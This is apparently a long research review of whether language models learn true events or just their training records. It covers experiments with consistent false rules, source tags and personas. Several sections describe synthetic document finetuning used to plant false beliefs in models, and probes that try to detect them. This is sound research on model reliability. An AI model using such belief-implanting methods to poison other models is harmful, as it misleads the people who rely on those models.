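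The correct answer received 64–72% of the combined probability of the correct answer and the selected false one, so the figure of 43–45% does not show that the models preferred the false answers. If the models had learned the choice of offset perfectly and copied frequencies, the two answers would have been equally probable, giving 50%. If they had copied frequencies without learning the choice, each false answer would have had a probability of 0.05 against 0.5 for the correct one, giving 91%. The models had therefore learned the rule only in part, and the low overall share may reflect less confidence in the correct product. The learnable and random corpora also contained different problems.

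One set of runs, in which Krestnikov varied the description length of the false answers, breaks the pattern. The length had four steps, labelled L = 1, 4, 16 and 64, where L = 1 is a single false rule. At L = 1 the correct answer's share was above 50% at every model size: 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters, 63.0% at 12 million, 57.5% at 26 million and 55.6% at 86 million. Correct and false solutions had almost identical lengths, so length cannot explain the excess. Although the false rule was as consistent as the correct one, it was perhaps harder to compute and so harder for the networks to learn, which would fit the smaller excess in the two larger models. The other three steps gave shares of 51–53% at 86 million parameters, so longer descriptions of the errors did not raise the correct answer's share.

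### When the corpus also contains a check

In the runs with a single false rule, nothing in the corpus indicates which of the two rules is true. The models therefore had no evidence like the newspaper reports about the ferry in the misdated bridge example. Their failure to favour the true rule reflects this lack of information as much as a tendency to follow records.

An earlier version of the preprint describes an experiment that added such evidence. Its false rule was a × b = a × (b − 1), so 10 × 5 was 40. Some texts reported that someone had counted the items and found 50. A model that used the counts to distinguish the correct rule from the false one should have assigned more probability to correct solutions. The counts had almost no effect, even when half of the texts included them. The loss on wrong solutions exceeded the loss on correct ones by at most 0.0008, compared with 0.0115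 for random errors in models of the same size.

Krestnikov attributes this to the mismatch being regular. The false rule always falls short by exactly *a*, so the model can learn the shortfall as one more rule. He also added explanations of the mismatch. Some texts gave a different excuse each time, and others gave the same correction. Pair accuracy on plain problems stayed between 48% and 50%.

An event-and-channel predictor would behave the same way, so this result does not rule out the idea that extra evidence exposes a faulty channel. Such a predictor would learn that the count is 50, that the faulty calculation gives 40, and that the two always differ by a. It would then continue each text in the style of its source. The test problems included no observations and did not ask what the count would be, so they did not prompt the model to output its estimate of the event.

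In another experiment, Krestnikov built tasks in which the result of one calculation had to pass a check from another area of mathematics. Models trained on a single false rule with these linked tasks had pair accuracies of 70.9% at 3.5 million parameters, 64.2% at 12 million and 60.5% at 86 million, against roughly 47–51% without the links. He measured only pair accuracy here, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and he declines to interpret the drop in accuracy with model size. If the result holds up under the corrected measure, it would suggest that a false rule loses its advantage when its consequences affect calculations that follow different rules. In a real archive, ice-cream sales records might provide a similar check on a faulty temperature log.

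### Swapped names in Wikipedia

Ordinary text has fewer exact rules than mathematics, so Krestnikov repeated the experiment with 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. Software found names, dates and other specific items, then replaced them in half of the training text. In the random version, it replaced each item with a random one of the same type. In the consistent version, it used the same replacement for an item each time, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo".

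Pair accuracy on 2,000 new paragraphs was about 70% for the random swaps and 46–49% for the consistent ones. The random-swap figure cannot be interpreted, because random swaps can produce too many false paragraphs to list. A model that copied frequencies would spread half of its probability so thinly over them that it would give the original a higher probability than the false version nearly every time.

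An attempt to calculate the share on simpler paragraphs, with one replaceable name each, failed for the same reason. Each paragraph had an average of 2,764 possible false versions, and their small probabilities added up to most of the total. Even models trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct version a share of only 1.7–5.6%, instead of nearly 100%.

The consistent swaps leave only one false version, so their result is interpretable. The models showed no preference for the original paragraphs, which agrees with the mathematics. On the simpler paragraphs of equal length, the share was 52.4%, close to the null value, but this test used only 25 problems.

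Some of these paragraphs are only loosely "false". For example, replacing both names in "Paris is the capital of France" can give "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", which is true. The consistent swaps still test whether a model favours one coherent set of texts over another, but they test less well whether it favours facts.

### How far the results reach

The work is a single-author preprint, and no independent team appears to have repeated it. The later version withdraws claims from the first after better controls, which is a good sign but also shows how much the conclusions depend on the measure. Krestnikov estimates that the pair accuracies he could not correct overstate the excess above chance by a factor of three to four.

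The results against random errors also vary with the type of network. On new problems, the correct answer's share was 56.8% and 54.9% for models of about 420 million and 470 million parameters with the recent Qwen3 design. For models of similar size with the older GPT-2 design, it was 52.3% in one run and 50.1% in another. The share against a single false rule was much steadier, staying between about 49% and 52% for models of 3.5 million to 474 million parameters. Follow-up runs used models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, but those models were still trained only on artificial mathematics, and for less than one full pass through the corpus.

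Unlike these small corpora, a large corpus has many subjects, many kinds of error and many links between them. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models at different stages of pretraining on surprising truths and common misconceptions, after showing them examples that were obviously true or false. The models moved back and forth between following what was true and following what sounded true, which hints that more pretraining alone does not make a model consistently follow either one.

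Other teams have put false documents into the pretraining data of language models. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) cites two such studies from 2025, one by Alber and colleagues and one by a team led by Zhang (not the Zhang of the chess study). Both compared the altered models with matched models trained without the false documents. This baseline is needed to measure how much the false documents changed the answers, but it does not by itself separate the effect of random errors from that of systematic ones.

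Abreu and colleagues come closer to that contrast, although they started from a pretrained GPT-2. Each simulated expert repeated the same false beliefs in every text it wrote, so one expert's errors are as consistent as a faulty thermometer's. The errors look random in the training data only when many experts contribute.

### What the answers leave open about representation

Krestnikov measured only outputs. A record-only predictor could produce the 50% share against a false rule by learning two procedures for producing solutions and using each half the time. An event-and-channel predictor could produce the same share by working out the correct answer, then estimating a 50% chance that the channel will change it. The 59% share against random errors doesn't distinguish the two predictors either, since a record-only predictor could also learn the regular solutions better than the irregular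 ones.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) use a small experiment to show how errors in the records could lead a network to represent truth internally. They trained a one-layer transformer on pairs of short statements, such as one about the capital of France and one about Churchill's nationality. Each text either had the correct answers in both statements or random answers in both, so a model that recognises the first statement as false can infer that the second is probably false too.

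Suppose half of the texts are correct and there are 100 possible answers. A model that ignores the first answer can reduce its average loss on the second answer to about 2.97. A model that checks the first answer against what it has memorised can reduce that loss to about 2.33, because it puts nearly all its probability on the correct second answer after a correct first one and spreads the probability evenly after a wrong one.

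Ravfogel and colleagues found that the network first memorised the facts and then developed an internal signal separating true statements from false ones, readable as a weighted sum of its internal activity. This is closer to an event-and-channel predictor than anything in the output figures, because the network both stores the correct answer and estimates whether the current text is reliable.

But the false answers in that experiment were random. If they had all followed a single false rule, tracking which of the two rules a text follows would have reduced the loss as much as tracking truth. If both rules were also equally common and equally easy to learn, the training loss would not indicate which one was true.

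The multiplication problems with learnable offsets would be a good place to look for the difference, because each false answer is the true product plus a known error. A researcher could search the network for the true product at a layer before the false answer forms, change that internal value by ten, and see whether the false answer also changes by ten.

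## Training on sources that differ in reliability

Krestnikov's models had no information about who had written a solution, so they could not connect errors with a source. Real texts often carry clues to their origin, such as a publisher's name. In another kind of experiment, the experimenter therefore labels training texts with their sources and adds systematic errors to the texts from some sources. The experimenter then tests the model on new claims from each source and on questions that name no source.

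Suppose two publishers sell guidebooks to bridges. Publisher P copies its dates from plaques, whose dates are always two years too early, and publisher Q checks the builders' accounts. The corpus also holds unmarked newspaper reports, which agree with Q's dates. For some new bridges, the corpus has one entry from each publisher and nothing else. The tester asks the predictor when one of these bridges opened, without naming a publisher.

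Since each date appears once, P's past errors should not affect this answer if a record-only predictor learned the two series of entries separately. If the model favors Q's date, it must have learned something about the publishers that it can apply to a new bridge. It may have learned that Q is right about bridges, or only that Q's entries tend to agree with other texts, a pattern it can use without estimating the event.

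### Tags that predict which definitions are useful

Two teams tried versions of this design in 2023, on models that are now old. One team, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, published its study in 2024 as *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters, by training it further on a smaller dataset of facts about 4,000 famous people.

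The researchers replaced each person's name with a random alias, so a training question might ask what "xyz" did, with the answer "Queen". Separate texts, which they call definitions, linked the alias to a name such as Cleopatra. Every definition began with one of two tags, each a random six-character string. In the first training stage, definitions with one tag always fitted the answers, and those with the other never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might link an alias to Socrates while the answers described someone who lived in Britain.

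The second stage introduced new aliases and contained only definitions, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was reliable. When the researchers then asked questions about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, because it contained no questions, and the training loss was almost identical for both kinds of definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this effect *implicit meta-learning*, meaning that ordinary training on the first set of texts changed how much the model later learned from each kind of text.

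They describe the differences as small but significant over 20 runs and show their size only in graphs. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

The main effect could come partly from the model learning less from the unreliable source, rather than more from the reliable one. The second stage also included definitions with a new tag, and when asked for names, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result. When they merged both stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

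A network trained from scratch showed the effect more weakly. Its aliases stood for whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the questions asked whether an alias's number appeared in a list of eight. The effect was statistically clear over 50 runs, so it does not depend on earlier training on a large body of text. With more training questions per alias, the model could reach 99% accuracy on new questions, but the definitions then made no difference, apparently because the model could work out the numbers from the questions alone.

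In a further run, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether the model relied more on a definition's tag or on how well the definition fitted the answers. When the tag gave no information about fit, the model learned well-fitting definitions better than ill-fitting ones. When the tag correctly indicated fit for 95% of aliases, the model learned ill-fitting definitions with the reliable tag better than well-fitting ones with the unreliable tag.

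This is poor reasoning about the event. A tag that is right 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1 that a definition is correct. But the training data also included five answers about each alias, and one firm contradiction, such as the wrong gender, is enough to rule the definition out. The model followed the tag despite such contradictions, like a reader who accepts a respected guidebook's date for the bridge despite newspaper reports of people still queuing for the ferry a year later.

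The researchers also found that, with the standard word order, linear probes on the model's activity during a question could not identify which tag had introduced the alias. The model therefore probably does not look up the source when it answers, and the difference seems to arise earlier, while it is learning the definition. In support of this, definitions with the reliable tag changed the network's parameters in directions more similar to those of the matching questions. If this explanation is right, the model, unlike an event-and-channel predictor, has no separate account of the source's reliability that it could revise later.

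*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a related experiment with more striking results but a weaker design for this purpose. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, on conflicting descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots from two invented outlets, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included unattributed descriptions, each matching one outlet's version. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. When the unattributed descriptions matched TechNews 100%, 90% and 75% of the time, the model gave TechNews's version in 98%, 100% and 92% of cases, respectively. When the two outlets were equally reliable, it did so in 60% of cases.

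Here the unmarked descriptions stood in for the truth, but they only repeated one outlet's claims, so the model could score well by learning which outlet unmarked text usually copies. The questions in the Krasheninnikov experiment are harder to answer this way. A definition that mentions Cleopatra does not contain the word "queen", so the model has to combine the definition with what it already knows about her.

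### Simulated agents with shared habits

In the other study from 2023, some sources were truthful more often than others. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that language models group the writers of their training texts into *personas*, clusters of writers with similar habits. A model that recognises a truthful persona could continue a text truthfully, even on a subject it has not seen that writer discuss.

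To test this, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on equations from simulated agents. Each equation began with the agent's label and used an invented operator with two possible meanings. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 if it means addition and 1 if it means subtraction. The researchers picked one meaning at random and called it true. Truthful agents used the true meaning 80–100% of the time, and untruthful agents used it 0–20% of the time.

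In the first experiment, two of four agents were always truthful and two were always untruthful, whatever the operator. In a comparison corpus, each agent was truthful on a different set of operators, so there was no truthful cluster. Joshi and colleagues trained linear probes on half of the operators to predict whether the model would give the true answer, then tested them on the other half. The probes scored higher when the corpus contained a truthful cluster. Without one, their scores varied more between runs, which the researchers attribute to arbitrary generalisation.

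A second experiment used seven agents and four operators, and left the fourth operator out of the training data for four of the agents. When the corpus included a truthful cluster, the model extended each agent's habits to the missing operator, giving true answers for the most truthful of the four and false answers for the least truthful. Without the cluster, it gave false answers even for the most truthful agent, apparently by copying a similar agent who was wrong about that operator.

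The researchers then trained probes to read the answers themselves from the network's last layer, just before it answered. The probes recovered the true answer in 92–100% of cases and the false answer in 79–96%, depending on the agent. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached only about 45–48% and 24–25%. The model seems to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the agent, much as an event-and-channel predictor would.

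But the resemblance is incomplete because, as with Krestnikov's single false rule, nothing in the four-agent data shows which meaning is true. The model can learn that each pair of agents agrees on a different meaning, but not which pair is right.

Joshi and colleagues also looked for personas in Alpaca, a post-trained model, using TruthfulQA. Probes of the model's activity while it read a question could predict whether its answer would be true, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%. Since the model had not yet answered, the researchers suspect the probes picked up the question's style or a false assumption in it.

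The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on some TruthfulQA questions with true answers. On unrelated TruthfulQA questions, the share of answers that human graders judged true rose from 32% to 58%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 7%. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, true answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while false answers lowered it to 31%. Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may come from learning patterns in the test, where "no" is often the correct answer. The researchers also say that the features behind a truthful persona may be spurious.

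### Agreement with other text

*Formality is Favored* directly tests the rival explanation. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, an open base model from Meta, on biographies of 1,000 invented people, giving one version of each person's facts in one style and a conflicting version in another. The model assigned a higher probability to the newspaper-style version than to the novel-style version in 63.9% of test statements, and to the correctly spelled version than to the poorly spelled one in 59.5%. The newspaper-style version still tended to get the higher probability when the test statements were written like a novel, so a match in style between training text and test statements cannot explain the result.

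The researchers suspected that the model had learned during pretraining that newspapers usually agree with other texts. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and added neutral biographies that supported one group or the other. The model showed almost no preference on other people's biographies when the groups had equal support. When one group had more support, the model preferred that group, even for people with only one biography from each group in the corpus.

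The same method removed the preference for newspaper style when neutral texts supported both versions equally, and reversed it when nine supported the novel version for every one that supported the newspaper version. The people were invented, so no newspaper could be right or wrong about them. In this experiment, agreement with other text was enough to create, remove or reverse the model's preference for a source.

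The theory behind the small experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues allows the same interpretation. They define the true answer for a given subject as the one that appears most often in the training data, and they hypothesize that false statements cluster in the same documents. In a set of news articles, 2.09% of the event mentions with a certain label were "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as expected by chance (0.09% against 0.044%). However, such labels normally record whether a text presents an event as having happened. Many of the "false" mentions may therefore be accurate reports that something did not happen, so the clustering is weak evidence that errors cluster.

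For a model that only reads, agreement with other text is also the main evidence about which source is right. A historian who compares two guidebooks is in much the same position, but discounts texts that copy one another and gives more weight to evidence with a separate origin, such as the reports about the ferry. The experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a model responds to the number of supporting texts, but it does not test whether the model can distinguish copied texts from independent ones.

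### Web addresses as source labels

Later work applied source labels to real pretraining data instead of invented biographies. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the source website's name before each document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without labels. This last phase matters for any test whose questions lack source labels. A model that saw labels throughout training averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests without them, while a model trained the ordinary way averaged 55.7%.

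With the unlabelled phase, a model of 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7%, the same as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. When the researchers replaced each website's name with a random string, the average was again 56.7%, so the benefit came from knowing which documents shared a source and did not depend on recognising a famous name. They suggest that the model may have learned to prioritise useful sources, or may have organised the corpus better without judging their quality.

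A user can also put a website's name before a question. Gao and colleagues tried this with 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, and Fact Monster, a trivia site:

| Website named before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

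Most of the 7.3-point gap on CommonsenseQA comes from the gain for Fact Monster. With up to 1,000 questions per test, none of the drops for 4chan exceeds about one and a half standard errors. The Fact Monster label may have helped because the model predicts more accurate answers from a more reliable website, or because a trivia site's pages resemble test questions and the label indicated a quiz. A difference in accuracy alone cannot separate these explanations, and the tests contained no claims on which the two websites systematically disagreed.

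*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares web addresses with other labels, including a quality score and the document's topic and format. Adding the address made the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fall faster during training, so a source label helps to predict records. A further problem with using the quality score as a guide to reliability is that it comes from a classifier trained on another language model's ratings of educational value.

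Most pretraining text has no source labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, gives this as one reason why language models find it hard to weigh sources, since they must tell them apart mainly by style. It suggests pretraining with labels as a possible remedy. Stating a source's reliability in the prompt may not be enough, as two models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) moved towards a predictor's hints even when told that the predictor was right 0% of the time.

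Some models form expectations about named outlets without special training. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports such expectations in models that process both images and text. It compares them with how Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades publishers, rates eight news outlets. The researchers treat a match as agreement with one professional standard, not as proof that the model is right about an outlet. The ratings are also records, and a model could have read them or articles that repeat them.

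### An experiment that would separate the two readings

To separate the two interpretations, an experimenter needs one source that other texts often copy and another whose claims fit independent evidence. For example, the experimenter could simulate two weather stations, with station A reading three degrees higher than station B, and decide which of them is correct. Unmarked newspaper reports copy the temperatures from one station. Unmarked diaries never give a temperature, but mention things that depend on it, such as frozen ponds and burst pipes.

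For each test day, the corpus contains one reading from each station and nothing else. Suppose station A reads 2 °C and station B reads −1 °C. Asking whether there was ice on the road is a better test than asking for the temperature. If newspapers usually copy A, even an event-and-channel predictor might give the temperature as 2 °C, because an unmarked text would probably contain that figure.

A record-only predictor could still learn from the diaries that frozen ponds go with low readings at B. The corpus should therefore never mention road ice on a day for which it gives a station's reading, and should explain elsewhere that wet roads freeze below 0 °C. A model that has formed a single estimate of the temperature could use it to answer the new question. The experimenter would train separate models on four versions of the corpus:

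| Newspapers copy | Diaries fit | Answer if the model follows the copied station | Answer if the model estimates the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | No ice | No ice |
| A | B | No ice | Ice |
| B | A | Ice | No ice |
| B | B | Ice | Ice |

Only the second and third versions can distinguish between the two interpretations. As a control, the experimenter could shuffle the diaries between days, which would keep their wording but remove their information about the stations. Any preference for the station the diaries had supported should then disappear. Adding a third station with a new label would show whether the model had learned to favour the good station or discount the bad one.

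The published experiments contain parts of this design. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used questions whose answers follow from a definition, and Li and colleagues varied how many texts supported each source, but neither team set copied claims against independent consequences. Krestnikov's counts were independent evidence of this kind, but his corpus had no source labels. Computing time should not be a serious obstacle, since one run of the two-stage Pythia experiment took about six hours on a single graphics processor.

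## Adding false or incomplete records to a model that already has knowledge

A pretrained language model already has information about almost any claim an experimenter might want to plant. If the experimenter trains it further on articles that give 450 °F as the right oven temperature for a cake, these new records conflict with the many recipes in its pretraining data that give 350 °F. Krestnikov's small networks had no earlier knowledge and were trained on the true and false rules together.

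*Synthetic document finetuning* is a common way to plant a claim in an existing model. An experimenter describes a world in which a false claim is true, and a language model turns the description into thousands of news articles, textbook passages and reports. The experimenter then trains the target model to predict these documents and tests how widely the claim affects its answers.

A record-only predictor should shift towards whatever the new documents repeat. An event-and-channel predictor could predict the documents equally well by attributing the figure of 450 to an unreliable channel and keeping its estimate of 350. But it could also change its estimate, since thousands of agreeing documents would be strong evidence if their writers had worked independently. A changed answer about cakes is therefore compatible with both kinds of predictor. Testing whether the claim affects answers on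 other subjects, and whether the effect weakens when the documents show signs of being false, is more useful.

### How far 24 false claims spread

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a post-trained open model from Meta, usually one claim at a time. They grouped the claims by plausibility, with two of the groups defined by whether the event came before or after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its training data end.

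| Group | Claims | Example | What the model already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic knowledge that contradicts the claim |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge that contradicts the claim on inspection |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of what happened |
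| After the cutoff | 5 | The US never applied the tariffs announced in April 2025 | No reports of the event |

The researchers compared training on synthetic documents with prompting and with editing the network directly. For prompting, a Claude model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation), and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, an algorithm that looks for the layer where a network stores an association, such as the one between cakes and 350 °F, and overwrites that association. AlphaEdit can make many edits at once, but each edit holds only one short association, so the researchers had to split each detailed story into single-sentence claims. They trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

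They first tested whether the model used a claim in tasks that did not mention it. For the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. They show most of the rates only in graphs. Prompting and synthetic documents both had strong effects, except on egregious claims in practical tasks such as writing code. Direct editing mostly failed. A model trained on the false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

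When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model still followed the claim when answering direct questions but applied it much less in distant reasoning. Varied documents may help a model connect the claim with its other knowledge. A simpler explanation is that they may already cover some of the tested consequences, because each description of a false world includes some of the claim's implications.

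When the researchers challenged the false claims, the model trained on synthetic documents mostly kept them, apart from some of the egregious ones, while the prompted model often gave them up. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also had it look for errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. In one example, the prompted model correctly answered that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, whereas the model trained on documents repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

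Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and let it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It switched between the claim and the truth partway through in at most 10% of cases. In a separate comparison of models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models followed planted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

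A model might follow a claim because it is playing a role. To test this, Slocum and colleagues set up situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. In these situations, a model prompted to pretend that the claim was true followed subtle claims and claims about past events much less often than the model trained on documents did. This is evidence against the idea that the document-trained model was simply playing a role.

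Text that contradicted the planted claim had more effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the finetuned model agreed with the claim substantially less. But an unaltered model moved about as far towards the false claim when the search returned the false account. Both models may simply follow authoritative text in the prompt, so this drop in agreement is weak evidence that the finetuned model had kept an estimate of the truth.

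### Planted claims inside the network

Slocum and colleagues also used linear probes to compare planted claims with ordinary knowledge. They trained the probes on 200 true and false statements about categories, such as whether a named airline is a company, and applied them to each planted claim and the truth it replaced. For most claims outside the egregious group, the probes classified the planted version as true and the original as false. They did the same for claims planted by prompting, although the prompted model often abandoned those claims when challenged. The probes may therefore partly detect whether the current text presents a claim as true.

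The researchers then checked whether any probe could separate planted falsehoods from real knowledge. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects that it had already learned about. Without the planted true claims, a probe could have succeeded just by recognising synthetic text. The researchers trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

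A probe may detect a claim that the model does not treat as false. One probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and partly on features that respond to normal or conventional things. The synthetic documents contained words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have responded to the documents' style.

The egregious claims gave the most mixed results. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. So the same model could look like a record-tracker or an event-tracker, depending on the question. These claims also needed more varied training text. For a false claim about a programming convention, agreement was 80% when the researchers trained on 40,000 different documents, but 50% when they repeated 2,000 documents for the same amount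 of training.

Indirect evidence may have made the true claims harder to displace in these cases. Texts about orbits, tides and satellite launches reflect the real law of gravity and contradict the false one. But pretraining text also states the real law directly, many times. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to a false answer predicted how well training would implant the false claim, with r² (the share of variation explained) near 0.6 on most measures. Direct statements and indirect evidence both affect that probability, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

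### Documents marked as false

In another set of runs, the researchers put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that the document was false and that someone had inserted it to mislead language models. A longer version of the notice also identified the errors. The notices weakened the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones, even though the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them.

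These notices describe the recording channel. An event-and-channel predictor that used them would learn to predict the documents without changing its estimate of the event. On the plausible claims, the finetuned models behaved more like record-only predictors.

The apparent credibility of the documents had little effect either. Learning was about the same whether they cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. The results of Krasheninnikov and colleagues seem to conflict with this, but their model had first seen many examples showing which tag went with reliable definitions. The synthetic documents gave no such training in what the notices meant.

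One version did prevent the model from adopting the false claims. The researchers trained it on conversations whose system prompt contained the false account and an instruction to pretend it was true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer followed the claims. A similar instruction at the top of documents reduced the claims' effect but did not eliminate it. Training can therefore confine a falsehood to one context, but simply stating that the text is false does not seem to be enough.

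### Smaller doses and many claims at once

These planted claims made up a larger share of the model's training data than most real errors do. In *Social Priors*, however, planted descriptions of AI users' motives changed a model's stated beliefs even when the documents made up only 1% of the training tokens. Each finetuned model's own planted description also scored as truer than the competing ones along a truth direction taken from the unaltered model.

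*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a more basic objection to taking such results as evidence of belief. Checking whether finetuning has planted a belief is essentially the same problem as checking whether an ordinary model holds one. Even after successful finetuning, the model may be playing a role or may apply the claim only in some contexts.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid training a new model for every claim. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each claim written in a tag before its document. They then placed a new claim in the tag and counted an answer as a success only if it followed the claim without citing the tag or prompt. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 9% without this training to 65% after training on 100 claims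 and 86% after 10,000. But these claims held up less well under challenge than claims planted by separate finetuning.

Hubinger and colleagues argued that a user can give a language model only observations. This tag is an attempt to specify an event directly. But the training documents show only that the text after a tag agrees with it, and a predictor that tracks only records could learn that too. Sutradhar and Roger therefore looked for signs of disbelief inside the network. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these words appeared more often when the tag held a false claim than when it held a true one, but in the finetuned model they appeared about equally often. The finetuned model could still represent falsity in some way that this word count misses.

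Finetuning on a single claim also made the model worse at distinguishing real places and things from invented ones, an ability that the model trained on thousands of claims mostly kept. An experimenter who plants one claim should therefore test unrelated facts too, in case the whole model has become less reliable.

### A city identified from its distances

In synthetic document finetuning, the records state the claim repeatedly. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether a model could learn a fact that no record stated. They finetuned GPT-3.5, a post-trained model from OpenAI, on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but the training data never gave its name.

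One distance puts a place on a circle around a known city, and distances from two more cities usually fix its position. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not guess a place's position from a nearby city. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance. With 500 comparison cities per place, these errors would largely average out, and an ideal calculation could find the position to within about 10 or 20 km.

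When asked which city a label stood for, the finetuned models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They also had to pick a local food from five options, with the four wrong ones from neighbouring countries. They gave the right food an average probability of 57%, although the finetuning data contained nothing about food. GPT-4 did better on these tests. GPT-3.5 did no better than its baseline when the researchers put up to 200 training examples in the prompt instead of finetuning it, so the finetuned models had probably combined the distances during training.

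Another task required models to pool random observations. Each training text recorded one toss of a coin, and the biased coins favoured one side with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.8. Telling these two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. When asked directly, every model's answers favoured 0.8. But the answers of models trained on the stronger bias usually favoured it by a wider margin, which let the researchers correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

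These success rates are now mainly of historical interest because both models are old. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes later evidence that a model finetuned to behave in a certain way can also describe that behaviour. It also offers a possible explanation for the results of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, which is that the model infers that a source is reliable because this would explain why other training data agree with it.

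The city result is stronger evidence that a model estimates an event than a correct answer copied from text would be. But ordinary text contains many distances from Paris. A model could match the similar distances for City 50337 to these and treat the label as another name for Paris, without estimating where either one is.

The researchers chose famous cities because less prominent ones caused problems. When the hidden city was Ankara, for example, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even though its data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Poor precision probably didn't cause the error, since the model could tell London from Paris, which are about 350 km apart, as are Ankara and Istanbul. Treutlein and colleagues blame a strong bias from pretraining towards well-known cities. How often a name appears in old records can therefore outweigh new evidence, even when nobody has planted a false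 statement.

### A false statement with evidence against it

None of these experiments puts a false statement and scattered evidence of the truth in the same new data. Slocum and colleagues included only support for each claim, and Treutlein and colleagues left out false statements. Krestnikov combined a false rule with counts that contradicted it, but his test problems did not require the model to predict the count.

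An experimenter could combine the two designs by inventing a town called Ardovan. Many guidebook entries, all copied from one source, place it in Portugal. Other documents never name its country but give its distances from known cities, which fit a spot in Hungary. No document mentions money, so the experimenter can ask the model which currency the shops in Ardovan accept.

| Prompt | Record-only predictor | Event-and-channel predictor | Event-only predictor |
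|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a guidebook entry on the town's country | Portugal | Portugal | Hungary |
| Give the distance to a city missing from the data | Fits Hungary | Fits Hungary | Fits Hungary |
| Name the currency, with no source mentioned | Euro | Forint | Forint |

A record-only predictor could answer the distance question by continuing the pattern of the other distances. For the currency, it would probably answer euro by associating Ardovan with Portugal, the only country named alongside it. An event-and-channel predictor would answer forint only if it gave the distances more weight than the guidebooks.

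Suppose Portugal and Hungary are the only possibilities and start out equally likely. If the guidebooks' common source is right nine times out of ten, it favours Portugal by 9 to 1. If each distance is so imprecise that it favours Hungary by only 3 to 1, two independent distances cancel out the guidebooks, and ten give odds of 3¹⁰/9, or about 6,600 to 1, for Hungary.

The number of guidebook entries does not appear in this calculation, because copies add no evidence. The experimenter could therefore train one model on 100 entries and another on 10,000, keeping the distances the same. An event-and-channel predictor that recognised the copying, for instance from shared wording, would answer forint in both cases. A record-only predictor would give the euro a higher probability with 10,000 entries than with 100.

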